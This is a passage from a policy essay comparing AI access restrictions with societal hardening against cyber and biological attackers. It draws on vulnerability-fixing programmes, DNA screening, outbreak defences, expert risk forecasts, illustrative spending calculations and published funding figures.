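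TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* quotes Anthropic's claim that this lowers the risk from every unknown flaw in the code, including any "already being quietly exploited". The claim is true of flaws in the part that becomes unreachable. If flaws were spread evenly through OpenSSH, a state that knew of ten would lose the use of about two. It would still get in with the others, but defenders would have disabled those two without having to find them.

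The same project helped against weaker attackers. In 94 cases, two or more settings combined to switch off a protection without warning the administrator. One such conflict, which had been in the software for 21 years, let anyone connect to servers whose owners thought they were requiring certificates. An attacker would need very little skill to exploit a mistake like that.

### Giving defenders the strongest model first

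Anthropic and OpenAI have both given their best hacking models to defenders before offering similar abilities to the public. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to launch partners including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). In June it added about 150 more from over 15 countries, including more from power, water and health care (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October it reorganised access into three levels. The least restricted is for a small group that tests systems such as power grids and flight controls, and Anthropic vets its members together with the American government (CNA, *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*).

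OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, also accepts approved individuals. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two levels of access. Blue removes the filters around a general model for defensive work, and Red gives access to models trained for security research, which refuse much less. In OpenAI's own test of advanced hacking requests, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% under Red, while the general model completed 2% under Blue. OpenAI checks identities, monitors use, and has required physical security keys for individual accounts since September.

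CNA reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, based on a survey of only some of them, but it gives no matching total of fixes. In a May progress update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic says that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier. Firefox normally updates itself, so these fixes probably reached most users quickly.

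Progress is much slower in open-source software, which anyone may use and which small groups, often volunteers, maintain. The table sets flaws against fixes.

| Programme and date | Flaws | Fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Glasswing, open-source scan, May 2026 | 530 serious flaws reported to maintainers | 75 |
| Glasswing, open-source ledger, November 2026 | 7,349 entries made public | 217 marked fixed, probably too low |
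| Patch the Planet, part of Daybreak, October 2026 | 1,995 findings in 68 projects | 679 written, 466 accepted |
| Codex Security, OpenAI's code scanner, June 2026 | No total; 30,000 collections of code scanned | 70,000 findings that people marked as fixed |
| ENISA, the EU's cyber agency, with OpenAI's models | 4 | 4 |

The ledger figure comes from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by Patrick Garrity, whose company sells information about vulnerabilities. Garrity compares the 217 fixes with 37,966 findings and calls the result damning. The comparison is unfair because Anthropic (2026) defines the larger number as every flaw Claude suspected, before anyone checked it. Garrity also reads a jump in duplicates, from two to more than 1,600, as a sign that others were finding the flaws first, but Anthropic defines duplicates as repeats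 within its own list.

The count of fixes is uncertain as well. In September, Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 flaws as patched, but its ledger marked only 202 as fixed. Garrity has found 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. All three numbers are small next to the thousands of flaws that Anthropic reported to maintainers. Some reported flaws were also less serious than they looked. Claude rated 91.5% of one set of flaws high or critical, but the maintainers rated only 51.3% of them that severely. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from a newer Anthropic scanning service and confirmed six, all of low severity.

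Schneier complains in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic expects people to trust its figures without seeing the details. Attackers could use those details, so Anthropic has a reason to withhold them until a fix exists. But that means outsiders can't check most of the claims for months.

Hardening is now limited by the capacity to fix flaws rather than to find them. By May several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) cites research finding that in 94% of the widely used open-source projects studied, fewer than ten people wrote more than 90% of the new code. Companies fix flaws faster because they are working on their own software. Customers of Anthropic's scanning product patched 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a weaker, publicly available model.

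A fix protects users only once they install it, and the programmes publish very little about installation. Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026) points out that a project can accept a fix long before all its users have it. If users of those 68 projects had installed half of the 466 accepted fixes, the work would have protected them from about 12% of the flaws it found. The best evidence of real protection is a single case, in which Poland's cyber agency, CERT Polska, used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in a brand of router. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that the agency confirmed that the maker's fixes prevented attacks it had already observed, but router owners still had to install them.

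A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. A state that already knew about the flaw can no longer use it against updated systems, but weaker attackers can now use it against the rest. A programme like Glasswing therefore hurts strong attackers most, and it may briefly help weak ones unless updates reach small hospitals as fast as they reach big banks.

Defenders may not have much time. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, and some people think GLM-5.3 already matched Mythos Preview in August. Anthropic and OpenAI have since tried to reach smaller defenders. Anthropic put Mythos 5 into its code scanner in August, so customers receive the results without using the model directly (The Next Web, *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds*, 2026). OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promises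 $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for essential services.

These programmes are also access restrictions, and they can hold back defenders. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports security researchers' complaint that the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. This fits Commey's point that withholding a model can hurt ordinary defenders more than it hurts states.

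### Checks on orders of DNA

A company that sells synthetic DNA can screen orders by vetting its customers, much as a chatbot company can, and by comparing each order with the genetic sequences of known dangerous organisms. Both checks are well suited to stopping the novice in Righetti's model, who has no samples and no employer with a laboratory.

A lone expert may never order DNA. Bruce Ivins, the suspect in the anthrax letters, already worked with anthrax. A group with Aum Shinrikyo's money could set up a respectable-looking company and hire qualified staff, though its purchases would leave records that police could follow. A state can make its own DNA, use samples from its own laboratories, or have a public health institute place the order. The scientists in Anthropic's September cases, several of them in state-supported programmes, would pass most customer checks.

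AI design tools weaken DNA screening that compares sequences against a list, because a newly designed sequence may resemble nothing on it. This again favours stronger attackers, since only those who can use such tools well would benefit. DNA screening should still stay effective longer than a restriction on a model, because an attacker can copy a model file for free but needs a machine, a supplier or a sample to get DNA.

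### Defences that don't depend on the disease

A mask filters particles whatever is in them. Clean indoor air, which buildings can provide by ventilation, filters or ultraviolet light, also works without anyone having to identify the disease. Let $R_0$ be the number of people whom one infected person infects on average when nobody takes precautions, and let *c* be the share of those infections that the precautions prevent. An outbreak shrinks if

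$$R_0\,(1-c) < 1$$

To end an outbreak of a disease with an $R_0$ of 3, precautions have to prevent more than two-thirds of infections. If clean air halves transmission and masks halve what is left, together they prevent 75%, and the outbreak dies out. For a disease with an $R_0$ of 8, the same precautions leave each infected person infecting two others on average, so the outbreak grows, but far more slowly than it would have.

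To get around these defences, a state would need a much more contagious disease. If Montague is right about how hard it is to predict spread, this is the hardest thing for a weapons programme to achieve. A state could instead choose a disease that doesn't pass through the air, or doesn't pass between people at all. Masks and filters would help less against such a disease, but one that doesn't pass between people can't cause a pandemic.

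A deliberate attacker also chooses when to attack. Filters that are already running protect people from the first day, but people put on masks only once they know there is an outbreak, so masks help more when the outbreak is detected early. Monitors can detect a disease that nobody expected by sequencing all the genetic material in wastewater instead of testing for one named disease. If infections double every four days, noticing the outbreak 12 days earlier means that an eighth as many people are infected when the response begins. A state with more material could cancel that gain by starting with eight times as many infections, so detection helps somewhat less against a large programme than against one person.

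Broad medical countermeasures are drugs and vaccines that work on whole families of germs. They are easier to design around than filters because they act on features of the germ itself, and a state can test its weapon against any drug already on sale. Influenza keeps evolving to escape its vaccines even without deliberate engineering. But no state can test a weapon against a vaccine that doesn't exist yet, so the ability to design and make new vaccines quickly should stay useful longer than a stockpile of old ones. Stockpiles remain useful against novices, who would probably use a known germ.

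Nobody has tested these measures against a deliberate epidemic. Confidence in masks and clean air comes from natural diseases and the physics of filtering. These are good evidence about transmission, but they don't show whether governments would install the equipment or people would use it.

### What reaches the strongest attackers

| Measure | Low tier | Middle tier | High tier |
|---|---|---|---|
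| Fixing known flaws | Stops most | Slows, if fixes go in quickly | Slows; doesn't touch zero-days |
| Finding unknown flaws, removing exposed code | Helps once users update | Helps once users update | Slows; uses up part of the stock of zero-days |
| Stronger logins | Stops most | Slows; stolen tokens get round it | Slows slightly |
| Network separation | Stops many | Slows, except at suppliers | Slows |
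| Detecting unusual behaviour | Stops many | Works only with a response in hours | Shortens long spying, if it notices |
| Offline backups | Stops ransomware from paying | Same, but not threats to publish | Limits sabotage; doesn't touch spying |
| DNA-order screening | Stops many novices, few experts | Slows | Doesn't touch |
| Early detection of outbreaks | Limits deaths | Limits deaths | Limits deaths, less against a large release |
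| Masks and clean air | Limits deaths | Limits deaths | Limits deaths; hard to design around |
| Broad drugs and vaccines | Limits deaths | Limits deaths | Limits some deaths; possible to design around |

The entries are judgements. Amazon's case supports several of the low-tier entries, and Anthropic's cases support some of the entries for the other two tiers, but the biological entries rest mostly on reasoning. The measures that do most against the high tier limit damage after an attack has begun. Measures that keep attackers out mostly stop the same people that access restrictions are meant to stop, but they keep working after those people have downloaded a model.

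Defenses other than hardening can also help against high-tier attackers. Deterrence holds states back from attacks that others would trace and punish, though it does little about spying or untraceable attacks. Securing a model's weights can keep the newest abilities from criminals and at least delay a state, but for hacking, open-weight models limit the benefit of that delay to months. Developers who monitor accounts have caught state groups and warned their victims.

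Hardening also strengthens deterrence by making attacks less rewarding. In the earlier example, a state that stood to gain 10 attacked because it expected to lose only 4. If clean air and quick vaccines cut the gain to 3, the state is better off not attacking, even though the victim is no better at tracing attacks.

Threats and backups do little to protect the minister's medical file. The hospital can keep it on a separate system, let very few people open it, and monitor who does, but an intelligence service that wants the file enough may still get it.

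## Where the next unit of spending does most

Developers, hospitals and governments already use both access restrictions and societal hardening, so the best way to divide new money between them depends on how much additional harm the next unit of money or effort would prevent in each. A hospital that already keeps offline backups, for example, gains little by buying a second set, however well backups work. People who argue about AI misuse usually compare all restrictions with all hardening, which can give a different answer.

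### A hundred units of harm

Suppose attackers who use AI cause 100 units of harm a year, where a unit could be a billion dollars or a thousand deaths. A government can buy either access restrictions or hardening for the same price. The restrictions prevent 80% of the harm from the low tier, 20% from the middle and 5% from the high, but only for half a year, until open-weight models catch up. The hardening prevents 20% of the harm from every tier, all year. The numbers are invented, though AISI measured a lag of close to half a year for hacking.

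| Tier | Harm if weak attackers do most | Restrictions prevent | Hardening prevents | Harm if states do most | Restrictions prevent | Hardening prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 | 24 | 12 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Middle | 25 | 2.5 | 5 | 20 | 2 | 4 |
| High | 15 | 0.4 | 3 | 70 | 1.8 | 14 |
| Total | 100 | about 27 | 20 | 100 | about 8 | 20 |

Two officials who agree on how well every measure works could still buy different packages if they disagree about how much harm each tier of attacker causes. If the middle tier causes 20 units of harm, the restrictions are the better purchase only when the low tier causes more than about 43.

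The result also depends on how long the restrictions last. If weak attackers do most of the harm, the restrictions prevent about 4.5 units of harm a month, so they need to last roughly four and a half months to match a year of hardening. That is within AISI's range for the lag, so an open model that arrives slightly sooner could reverse the first year's result. If states do most of the harm, the restrictions prevent less than hardening does even if they last the whole year, because they prevent only 15.5 units.

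The example leaves out harm that attackers do without AI. If they caused another 50 units that way, hardening would prevent 10 of those and the restrictions none. Hardening would then prevent 30 units in total and the restrictions 27, even where weak attackers do most of the harm. The flat 20% also overstates the effect of hardening on states, since many measures work better against weak attackers. With rates of 30%, 20% and 10% for the three tiers, and without the extra 50 units, hardening prevents 24.5 units if weak attackers do most of the harm and 14 if states do. The restrictions still prevent more than hardening in the first case and less in the second, but by smaller margins.

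### Why the better package can be the worse next purchase

A developer first spends money on the easy restrictions, such as training a model to refuse and adding a filter. Later spending makes the filter somewhat harder to beat. Suppose each further unit spent on restrictions prevents a third as much harm as the one before, while each further unit spent on hardening prevents a fifth of the remaining harm.

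| Unit of money | Spent on restrictions, prevents | Spent on hardening, prevents |
|---|---|---|
| First | 27 | 20 |
| Second | 9 | 16 |
| Third | 3 | 13 |
| Fourth | 1 | 10 |

A government with one unit of money to spend should put it into restrictions here, but a government with four should spend one on restrictions and three on hardening. That split prevents about 63 units of harm, after allowing for victims both measures would have protected. Spending all four on hardening prevents 59, and spending all four on restrictions prevents only 40. Nobody knows the real curves, but a developer that has spent years improving its filters is presumably far down the left-hand column, while one that has just released a capable model with hardly any safeguards is at the top.

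Spending on hardening can also run into a bottleneck. Suppose an AI model finds 1,000 flaws in a piece of software, its maintainers can fix 100, and users install 80 of the fixes. Paying for a search that finds 2,000 flaws would protect no one else, but paying for enough maintainers to fix 200 could close up to 80 more. Open-source maintainers are already struggling with the flaws that AI has found, so a small grant for repairs would probably help them more than a larger one for further searching.

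Hardening takes effect more slowly than access restrictions but keeps working. If the hardening package takes a year to install, it prevents no harm in the first year and 20 units of harm in each year after that, or 80 by the end of the fifth year. The restrictions would have to last about 18 months to prevent as much. A government that funds both prevents about 107 units, because the restrictions cover part of the year before the hardening is ready. Delaying the arrival of open models by a month would then prevent 4.5 more units if weak attackers do most of the harm, and 1.3 if states do. Finishing the hardening a month sooner would prevent 1.7 more in either case.

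More spending may not buy the extra month of restriction, however, because the most permissive capable developer determines when restriction ends. A government has more control over how soon it starts hardening. Restrictions also have to be renewed for every new capability, while an offline backup made in response to last year's model is still useful against this year's.

These figures describe average years, and a rare catastrophe can outweigh them. A 1% yearly chance of an attack that does 10,000 units of harm adds 100 expected units a year, as much as all the ordinary attacks together, yet nine decades out of ten would pass without one. If the attacker is a lone individual, the restrictions prevent another 40 expected units and the hardening 20. If the attacker is a state, the restrictions prevent 2.5. An official who set budgets from recorded losses would usually miss this attack, which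 accounts for half the expected harm.

### What biosecurity experts forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey that is one of the few attempts to estimate the risk of such a catastrophe and the effect of defences against it. The institute questioned 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters, apparently in the same survey from which Righetti took his rates of laboratory success. Of the experts, 78% had a doctorate and 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory work. Respondents estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change under different assumptions about AI and defences.

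| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but AI companies and DNA suppliers take precautions | 0.4% |

The package of precautions requires developers to keep the weights of frontier models closed and protect the models against jailbreaks, and major economies to make companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders. The experts estimate that it would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI adds in the influenza scenario. For an epidemic at the survey's threshold of 100,000 deaths, lowering the annual risk from 1.25% to 0.4% means 850 fewer expected deaths a year. At the value per death implied by GovAI's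 summary of Righetti's estimates, preventing those deaths is worth about $10 billion a year.

The 0.4% forecast reflects restriction and hardening together, so a government can't use it to decide which to fund next. CSIS also pairs the two, calling safeguards on models and oversight of DNA synthesis critical choke points, and argues that no single measure is enough. The forecast assumes a rule against publishing the weights of very capable models, but no such rule exists and several developers publish them. Without that rule, more of the protection would have to come from DNA screening.

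The survey also can't show how the risk divides among tiers, because an epidemic caused by people could come from a lone attacker, a state or a laboratory accident. Some of the panel came from workshops on AI and biosecurity, whose attendees may worry more than other biologists, though the superforecasters gave similar answers. Most of the survey's participants thought AI would not match the best team of virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

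Solving a laboratory problem on paper differs from making a virus, so a high test score does not by itself mean that the risk is now several times the baseline. The institute also checked how forecasters would react to evidence from a real laboratory. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a second survey, in which 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted the results of Hong and colleagues' randomised trial of novices. The median forecaster expected 12% of the novices to finish the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Virologists made the worst predictions, at 30% and 40%.

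Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the results. Their median estimate of the chance of a large outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Thirty of them didn't change their estimate, and nine raised it. They also estimated the risk if a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. The median rose to 0.7% in that case, and to 1.3% if half the novices succeeded. So a lab result would change their estimates, but less than proportionally, since a fivefold gain for novices only about doubled their estimate of the risk. They didn't expect such a result soon. Their median forecast for the success rate of novices with AI was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

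The median figures are also uncertain because the forecasters disagreed widely. In the first round, a quarter of them put the chance of an outbreak below 0.005%, and a quarter put it above 1%. An official who believed the lower estimates would spend 200 times less on the problem than one who believed the higher estimates.

### What companies, foundations and governments spend

No large developer seems to publish what it spends on refusals, filters and account checks, or on guarding its weights. Outsiders can therefore see some of the spending on hardening but almost none of the spending on restrictions, and can't work out how far returns have diminished on either.

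OpenAI's promise of $1 billion in subsidised help is the largest sum a developer has announced for hardening. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that the offer goes first to operators of essential services in the United States, and that OpenAI plans to extend it abroad. Much of the help is presumably access to OpenAI's own products. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, a May 2026 programme, likewise gives vetted developers and American government partners access to a restricted OpenAI biology model for defensive work.

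The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, has separately promised at least $1 billion for four programmes, covering resilience to AI, diseases, jobs and community groups. Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* announced the money for the following year. Zaremba's *AI 時代のレジリエンス*, the Japanese edition of an essay from June 2026, put the first resilience grants at more than $130 million. The resilience programme also covers children's use of AI and the safety of models, so not all of this money is for defence against attackers. It is still a steep rise from the $7.6 million that the nonprofit gave away in 2024, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*.

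The Hewlett Foundation (2026) promised $100 million over five years for security and emerging technology, including protecting power grids, water systems and hospitals against AI-enabled threats. That averages $20 million a year, which must also cover biotechnology, quantum computing and international rules.

In autumn 2026 the British government announced a larger package. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* lists £100 million for an AI biosecurity laboratory, £65 million for biological surveillance and medical countermeasures, £120 million for AISI, £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield" and £70 million for a centre that will look for flaws in critical infrastructure, a total of £415 million. AISI's share mainly supports testing models, which helps developers and officials decide what to restrict. Most of the rest is for hardening, although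 the government has said little about what the laboratory will do. For comparison, Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes an earlier AISI programme worth £5 million, with grants of up to £200,000.

OpenAI and Anthropic are adding up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits cost the companies the computing used, which is probably well below the listed price. They can't pay for a nurse, a vaccine factory or someone to replace a hospital's old computers.

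| Spending | Known amount | Who bears the cost | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, filters, account checks | No public figure | Developers, and honest users whom the filters block | Possible victims everywhere |
| Weight security | No public figure | Developers | The developer, which keeps its trade secrets, and possible victims everywhere |
| OpenAI's help for essential services | $1 billion | OpenAI, partly in its own products | Operators and the people they serve; OpenAI, if they become customers |
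| OpenAI Foundation's first resilience grants | Over $130 million | The foundation | Grant recipients and the public |
| Hewlett Foundation's initiative | $100 million over five years | The foundation | Grant recipients and the public |
| British package | £415 million | British taxpayers | Mainly people in Britain |
| Credits for British biosecurity | Up to £200 million | OpenAI and Anthropic, in computing | Researchers, the British public, and both companies if researchers come to depend on their models |

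### Who has a reason to pay

A developer that blocks dangerous requests pays for the filter and loses some annoyed customers, who may move to a rival with looser filters, while the people it protects are mostly strangers. It has more reason of its own to secure its model weights, which are worth a great deal to it. It should be willing to spend up to the value of its own secrets on guarding them, but that is less than the harm a thief could do to everybody else.

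Suppose separating a hospital's network costs $200,000 and would on average save the hospital $150,000 in ransoms and repairs, and save its patients $300,000 in lost care and exposed records. The measure is worth more than twice its price, but the hospital loses $50,000 if it pays for it alone. A grant of a little over $50,000 would make the measure worthwhile for the hospital, so each public dollar would bring about $9 of protection. A grant for something the hospital would have bought anyway brings none. The best next unit of public money may therefore go to a measure that its owner is already close to buying, even if another measure prevents more harm in total.

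Governments can also make others pay for protection. In the UK government's *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026), the minister announced £90 million of new investment, but told British businesses that government could only set standards and share intelligence, not take their decisions for them. He described basic cyber hygiene as "no longer optional". A common rule would suit DNA suppliers, because a company that screens its orders bears a cost that a careless competitor avoids. American officials have used funding to promote screening, through a White House framework and conditions on the synthetic DNA that researchers buy with National Institutes of Health grants.

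Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper, that firms and countries have a selfish reason to pay for societal hardening. Jackson expects damaging AI incidents to become a normal part of life, as accidents are in any complicated technical system. If so, a country's success depends on AI's benefits minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that builds the best AI first could fall behind one that adopts it later and copes better with those problems.

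In a hypothetical example, one country gains 100 units a year from AI and loses 40 to incidents, keeping 60. A second country starts a year later, gains 90 and loses 10, keeping 80. It catches up four years after the first country started and leads from then on. Jackson thinks that resilience matters more as incidents become more severe and spread more easily between systems, and that firms, cities and states can build it without waiting for national policy.

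Jackson's argument works best when the people who pay for hardening are also the people who would suffer without it. A bank that recovers quickly from an attack can win customers from one that doesn't. But a country that stops a contagious disease at its source also protects countries that spent nothing, so it gains no advantage over them. The competitive reason to harden is therefore stronger for ordinary hacking than for an engineered epidemic. Jackson is also concerned with more than attackers, and many of his examples are mistakes by AI agents that companies had deployed themselves.

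Developers have their own reasons to promote hardening. TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million* quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying of the risks from advanced AI that "no company can sufficiently mitigate these on their own". He is probably right, and the British and American taxpayers who pay for a society-wide response would also bear some of the cost of a product OpenAI sells.

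### What each of the four views would buy next

People who want to keep AI from the many weak attackers should spend the next unit of funding where attackers refused by a model would have the most trouble getting the same help elsewhere. That probably means biology, and developers whose safeguards are still poor, since further improving the best filters adds little. They might also pay developers to leave dangerous biological data out of the training data for open-weight models. This advice would be weaker if an open-weight model helped novices in the laboratory as much as the best closed models do, or if current models again failed to help novices in a new trial.

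If societal hardening comes first, the next spending should go to the bottleneck. In software, that is the people who fix flaws and install updates in small hospitals, and in biology it is DNA screening and earlier detection of outbreaks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports that participants in a 2025 meeting in Washington thought measures outside the model were currently the most actionable. Some called detection and preparedness "no-regret" spending because it helps in many emergencies.

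The same report shows how such spending can fail. BioWatch, an American programme to detect the release of biological agents in cities, kept raising false alarms over natural microbes, and officials lost trust in it. If spending on hardening usually failed this way, the 20% in the example would be too high. At 5%, hardening would prevent less harm than the restrictions, even where states do most of the harm. A long delay in the spread of dangerous abilities would also favour restrictions. In the example, the delay would have to reach about 18 months, assuming the government counts benefits over five years and hardening takes one year to install.

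People who see strong attackers as the main danger should spend the next unit on intelligence about large weapons programmes, ways of checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, and the capacity to make vaccines fast. They have little reason to pay for better chatbot refusals. They would have to reconsider if novices began to complete every step in laboratory trials, or if investigators traced a serious attack to someone who clearly could not have carried it out without AI. For hacking, the best use of money depends on the share of harm that comes from small operators. Police and insurers could help to establish that share by sorting ransomware losses by gang.

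Finally, someone who would give each tier its own defence should spend on the tier with the least protection. That may be the middle one, since developers' thresholds mostly describe novices or very strong teams, and deterrence is aimed at states. The money could fund tests of how much a model helps a competent group, or weight security that would stop a crime syndicate. But a measure that works against only one tier must prevent a larger share of that tier's harm to match one that works against all of them. If general hardening prevents 20 units of harm and the middle tier causes 25, a measure against that tier must prevent 80% of its harm to do as well. If states cause 70 units, a measure against them needs to prevent only about 29%. Evidence that defenders often mistake one tier for another would also count against this approach.

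Several of these facts would be fairly cheap to establish, though the money would come from the same budget. In the example, an official who thought the two divisions of harm equally likely would buy hardening, which prevents 20 units either way, while restrictions would prevent about 17 on average. If she could first learn who does the harm, she would buy restrictions in one case and hardening in the other, and prevent about 23 on average. The gain is roughly a sixth of what hardening alone prevents, so she should be willing to spend up to about a sixth of the package's price to find out.

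This kind of knowledge goes out of date quickly. One participant at the Washington meeting pointed out that the research then guiding policy on AI and biology had appeared in 2024 and tested models from 2022. The trial of novices is going out of date too. Judging by the forecasters' answers, repeating it with current models could more than triple their estimate of the risk or leave it unchanged.
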